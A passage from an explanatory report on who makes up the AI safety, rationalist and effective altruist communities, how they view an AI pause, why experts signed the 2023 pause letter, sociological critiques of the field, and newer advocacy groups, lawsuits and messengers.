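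| Location | 49% United States, 7% United Kingdom, 7% Canada | – |

About 58% of the LessWrong respondents worked or studied in computing, including 15% in AI. The most common route to the site, taken by 22%, was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction by Yudkowsky.

Both surveys probably over-represent the most committed people. Of the LessWrong respondents, 27% had written a post that reached the site's front page, and the organiser refused to believe that this was true of users in general. The effective altruism survey's analysts also suspect that less involved people are less likely to answer. They could match fewer than a quarter of the 2022 respondents to a 2024 response, so comparing the two years largely means comparing different people.

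A wider circle reads Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Its *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975 responses. These readers had a mean age of 37.6, compared with 50.0 for participants in a large survey of American adults, according to *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*. The blog's readers are somewhat older than the people who answer the two community surveys.

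The same kinds of people are overrepresented among Americans who have merely heard of effective altruism. Rethink Priorities found in its early 2025 Pulse survey that men were two to three times as likely as women to have heard of it. Awareness peaked between the ages of 25 and 45 and rose with income and education. Among people who had been to university, those who went to one of a group of elite institutions were more likely to have heard of it.

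Women who hear of effective altruism seem about as likely to join the movement as men who do, so the imbalance between the sexes seems to come mainly from who hears of it. If men are two to three times as likely as women to have heard of effective altruism, they make up 67% to 75% of the people who have, and 69% of respondents to the community's own survey were men. This estimate is rough, because only about 1 to 2% of the 5,600 Americans in Pulse, perhaps a hundred people, could explain the term, and the community survey is international.

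### How many members want a pause

Many members of these communities joined for reasons other than AI. Only 24% of the LessWrong respondents considered themselves part of the AI alignment community, while 29% said "sorta" and 47% said no. The median respondent expected the singularity in 2040, though many would probably give an earlier date now, after two years of rapid progress.

Global poverty dominated early surveys of effective altruists, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, but how far AI has displaced it is disputed. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 250 active effective altruists in early 2024. Its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reported that they found AI risk less promising than global health or animal welfare. About 30% approved of the movement's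 shift towards longtermist causes, and about 35% disapproved. When asked to predict the others' answers, participants had expected much more support.

A researcher from Rethink Priorities objected that its own, larger surveys showed a divided movement. The most involved people, including more than 500 employees of effective altruist organisations, put AI risk and biosecurity first, while less involved people leaned towards global poverty. AE Studio had asked how promising each cause was, so a respondent could call all of them promising. Rethink Priorities had instead asked how much of the movement's resources each should get, which is closer to what people usually mean by a priority. On that measure, AI risk leads among the most involved members, but other causes come close.

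There is very little evidence on whether members want a pause. An undated, informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum got 39 votes:

| Preferred policy on AGI | Votes |
|---|---|
| Never build it | 5 |
| Pause now in some form | 10 |
| Pause if a particular event or threshold occurs | 8 |
| Regulate in some other way | 12 |
| Neutral | 2 |
| Accelerate in a safe American lab | 2 |

Fifteen of the 39 voters (38%) wanted to stop at once. The margin of error would be about 15 points even if the voters were a random sample of the forum's readers, and people with strong opinions are the most likely to vote in such a poll. Still, the poll shows that the forum's readers hold almost every position on the question. In a companion poll with 27 votes, roughly 70% thought it acceptable to work for an AI company in some role, and about half of those would accept a job making the models more capable.

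Concern alone can't explain the split. In another poll in the series, the median voter gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe with mass loss of life, and the median voter considered a 1% risk enough to make developing AGI unacceptable. Someone who held both views should want to stop development. But very few people answered these questions, and they may not be the same people who voted on the pause. Some voters may also doubt that a pause would reduce the risk.

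People in these communities who oppose a pause usually do so because of that doubt. They argue that the most careful companies would be the ones to stop, that safety researchers need access to advanced models, and that chips would accumulate during the pause and speed up progress afterwards. Supporters reply that a binding international agreement would stop careless companies too, and that researchers still have plenty to learn from existing models. Whether a pause would work therefore depends largely on who would be bound by it and how anyone would check compliance, so people who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether it would work.

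Prominent members of the field are more worried than its other members, but their views on a pause are no clearer. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk in February 2026. The median respondent saw a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, five times the median that AI researchers gave in 2023. Asked which fields most deserved more resources, they favoured advocacy and policy over technical research, which only 15% chose. The survey did not offer a slowdown or pause as an option, but one respondent wrote that this should be its own category and deserved "much more" effort because the alternatives looked so fragile.

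The same respondents agreed more about a different danger. Of the 59, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent dictatorship. On average, they slightly favored putting fewer resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, the danger the field is best known for. They may have meant only that the risk of people seizing power was more neglected, because the question asked about changes from current levels.

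### Why experts signed the 2023 letter

Many of the first experts to sign the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause did not expect extinction. In the spring of 2023, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023, *Why They're Worried*). The Future of Life Institute had personally invited hundreds of researchers and people in industry to sign before it published the letter, so many of the early signatories had been invited.

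Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". He valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Another signatory had not read the whole letter.

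The signatories mostly wanted to get people's attention. Some hoped to give AI companies an excuse for caution, because a firm that slows down alone risks falling behind. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, thought that regulators could make a difference, though a thousand signatures would not. Others wanted the public to understand how little anyone, including the developers, knew about the models' inner workings.

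Most of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed mentioned jobs when asked what worried them. Many also mentioned misinformation, fraud, weapons, users becoming attached to chatbots, and the concentration of wealth in a few companies. These concerns are close to those of the ethics researchers who criticized the letter. A few signed because of the risk of extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

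The study was a paper for a university course, and it does not report how many people had each motive. Three-quarters of those contacted did not contribute, and MIT is overrepresented because the students wrote to nearly every early signatory there. Contributors approved how the paper presented them, which guards against misquotation but let them tone down what they had said. These limitations make it risky to estimate what share of early signatories had each motive. The paper is still good evidence that their reasons were very different, since it quotes many of them by name.

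These experts answered within about two months of the letter, when GPT-4 was the most advanced model on the market. Some may fear extinction more now, and others may have lost patience with open letters.

### What critics say about the field's culture

Sociological critics think the close ties between these communities shape what their members believe. In the best-known study, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

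The study examines four of its activities:

- Web forums and career advice bring in newcomers and direct them to jobs in the field.
- Forecasts about AI give members a common picture of how soon the danger might arrive.
- Safety research, much of which circulates on the same forums, turns that picture into technical problems.
- Prize competitions pay people to work on questions that the community has chosen.

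Each activity supports the others. A student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a university club, take career advice from an effective altruist organisation, get a job at an AI company and then post research on the forum where they first came across the idea. People who followed that path now advise governments, so Ahmed and colleagues think outsiders need to understand the culture to evaluate its claims.

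Money made this growth possible. The study singles out the FTX Future Fund, through which Sam Bankman-Fried gave large sums to effective altruist and longtermist projects in 2022. The fund dissolved that year when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, but the community continued. The journal First Monday published the study in a special issue on AI and power. The issue's editors argued in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications.

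People in the field have hardly responded to the study directly. A LessWrong post sharing it got three comments, which were about readability and formatting. But some insiders and sympathetic observers have raised related concerns. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its faults. One of the 59 leaders surveyed in 2026 thought that most AI safety fellowships served as "internship programmes for the labs", which was fine, but that the field should do more.

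The survey of those leaders also started an argument about this problem. A critic objected that the organisers had invited people who mostly shared one outlook, given them memos by central figures, polled them and then presented the results as what leaders in the field believed. The critic estimated that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about the subject. An organiser agreed that there was some effect of this kind but thought it was small, because participants had voted on which memos to promote and many had probably answered before reading them. The objection matters most for the 43 people who wanted more work on human seizures of power, which was recommended in several of the popular memos. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they had all just read the same case for it than if they had reached the view separately.

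The sociology of the field can show how much weight to give to a consensus inside it, and the criticism is strong on that point. It doesn't settle whether AI could escape control. People can come to a true belief through a club, a grant or a Harry Potter story, and critics of the field have employers and social circles too. The concern is also older than the community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, which draws on the work of Ahmed and colleagues, traces it to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of machines coming to dominate people.

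The claim that the field forms one coherent community is less convincing, because its members disagree about a pause, whether to work for AI companies, and how much AI matters compared with malaria or factory farming. A later interview, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, presents the field as continually renewing its own sense of urgency and rooted largely in American fear of China. That fear did influence some members, and Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead. But in the dispute of autumn 2026, the politicians who invoked China most loudly opposed a slowdown.

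Philosophers have also questioned the boundaries of the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss a simple definition of AI safety as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They find that this definition conflicts with how the field's researchers and organisations talk. It would also count the work of the ethics researchers who criticised the pause letter as AI safety.

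### Protesters, lobbyists and new allies

Since 2023, organisations have tried to take the subject beyond these circles. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI development, organises volunteers and demonstrations. Holly Elmore, who founded its American branch, spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's offices in March 2026. After a violent attack that spring by someone who had apparently absorbed writing about AI and extinction, the group condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

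Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that such an attack was foreseeable because a technical community raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into politics. One attacker is little evidence for this explanation, and mass movements have violent fringes too. There is better evidence that the movement lacks a broad coalition. Opponents of data centres won local votes across the United States in November, while protests against superintelligence have remained small.

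The size of the new groups is hard to establish. Searches found no audited membership figure for PauseAI and no figure at all for ControlAI's mailing list. ControlAI (2026) has published other numbers for the period from December 2024 to January 2026, and they measure very different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 30,000 | People in the United States and Britain who contacted lawmakers through its website |
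| More than 160,000 | Messages those people sent |
| More than 20 million | Combined subscribers of the video creators it worked with |

The smallest number is the most informative because it counts people who actually wrote to their lawmakers. They sent about five messages each, as one would expect when every voter has two senators and a representative, so counting messages makes the campaign look about five times as large as counting people. The 20 million is only potential reach, since many subscribers never watch a given video and someone who follows three of the creators is counted three times. All the figures come from a ControlAI report that also appeals to donors.

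Even 30,000 people are far more than have answered any LessWrong survey. Some surely belong to the older communities, but most probably don't, because those communities seem to be small. Nobody appears to have surveyed this larger group, so it isn't known whether its members are as young, male and highly educated as the first audience.

Well-known newcomers signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence, including Steve Bannon, the former strategist to Donald Trump; Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster; Prince Harry; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Vatican on AI. Few other political statements could get all their signatures. If the 2023 signatories are a guide, they had different reasons for signing, and a populist who distrusts technology companies may want quite different laws from a friar who worries about human dignity.

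Religious bodies and trade unions have millions of members and long political experience, both of which the first communities lacked, but their leaders speak for those members only loosely. The Catholic Church has more than a billion members, and a pope's call for moral discernment doesn't commit any of them to campaigning for a pause. Unions have fought mainly over jobs, as Hollywood's writers and actors did when they went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Unions could be allies in a campaign to slow AI down without ever mentioning loss of control, but they could also drop out once employers agree to protect jobs.

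Consumer groups have also gone to court. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. An argument that spread through web forums has now reached lawyers who usually handle cases about unsafe products and misleading sales. The lawsuit is evidence of what the organisations' leaders want, but not of how many of their supporters agree or had heard of the risk beforehand.

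### Whether it matters who the messengers are

Some people in the field worry that the public dismisses warnings about AI because they come mostly from well-educated white men with technical jobs. This can hardly be a direct cause for most Americans, because they don't know who these people are. In Rethink Priorities' Pulse survey, only 4% claimed to have heard of Open Philanthropy, long the field's largest charitable funder. Even that figure may be too high, since twice as many claimed to know a phrase the researchers had made up.

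Polls repeatedly find that women are more cautious about AI than men and more willing to support a pause. If people mainly took their cue from messengers who resemble them, men should be more worried. The mostly male messengers could still be making women less concerned than they would otherwise be, but concern is clearly not limited to people like them.

People who reject the warnings seldom seem to mention who issued them. In 2023, researchers asked Americans who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement why they disagreed, and sorted the answers of about 340 people. The most common reply, from 36%, was that other problems mattered more, while 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, 22% said it was not a threat yet, and only 3% compared the idea to science fiction. Distrust of the signatories was not among the recurring themes. But people don't always know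 what shaped their opinion, and few would volunteer that they had ignored a warning because of the speaker's sex or education.

Reputation does seem to matter to the few people who know these communities. Of the Americans who could explain effective altruism, 65% to 70% viewed it favourably and 20% to 28% unfavourably. Those who had also heard of FTX rated it about a point lower on average than those who had not. The scandal may have caused that gap, although people who follow financial news could differ from others in many ways.

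When Rethink Priorities described effective altruism to people who had never heard of it, listing AI among its concerns, 57% responded favourably and 7% unfavourably. The idea appealed to 67% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans. Women, Black Americans and Hispanic Americans were more favourable than average but less likely to have heard of the movement. The first audience therefore seems to have been narrow more because of where its members looked for recruits than because other people disliked their ideas. However, AI was only one item in a description that dealt mainly with charity, so the result is weak evidence of how these groups would react to a warning about extinction.

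Searches found no experiment that gave people the same warning about AI from different messengers, such as a nurse, a pastor and a software engineer. Even if such an experiment found no difference, the messengers' backgrounds could still influence journalists and lawmakers, who know who is speaking. David Sacks has tried to discredit calls for regulation by pointing to the people behind them, which suggests he thinks his audience cares who they are. The early members also decided which dangers to study and which policies to draft, years before most of the public had heard of either.
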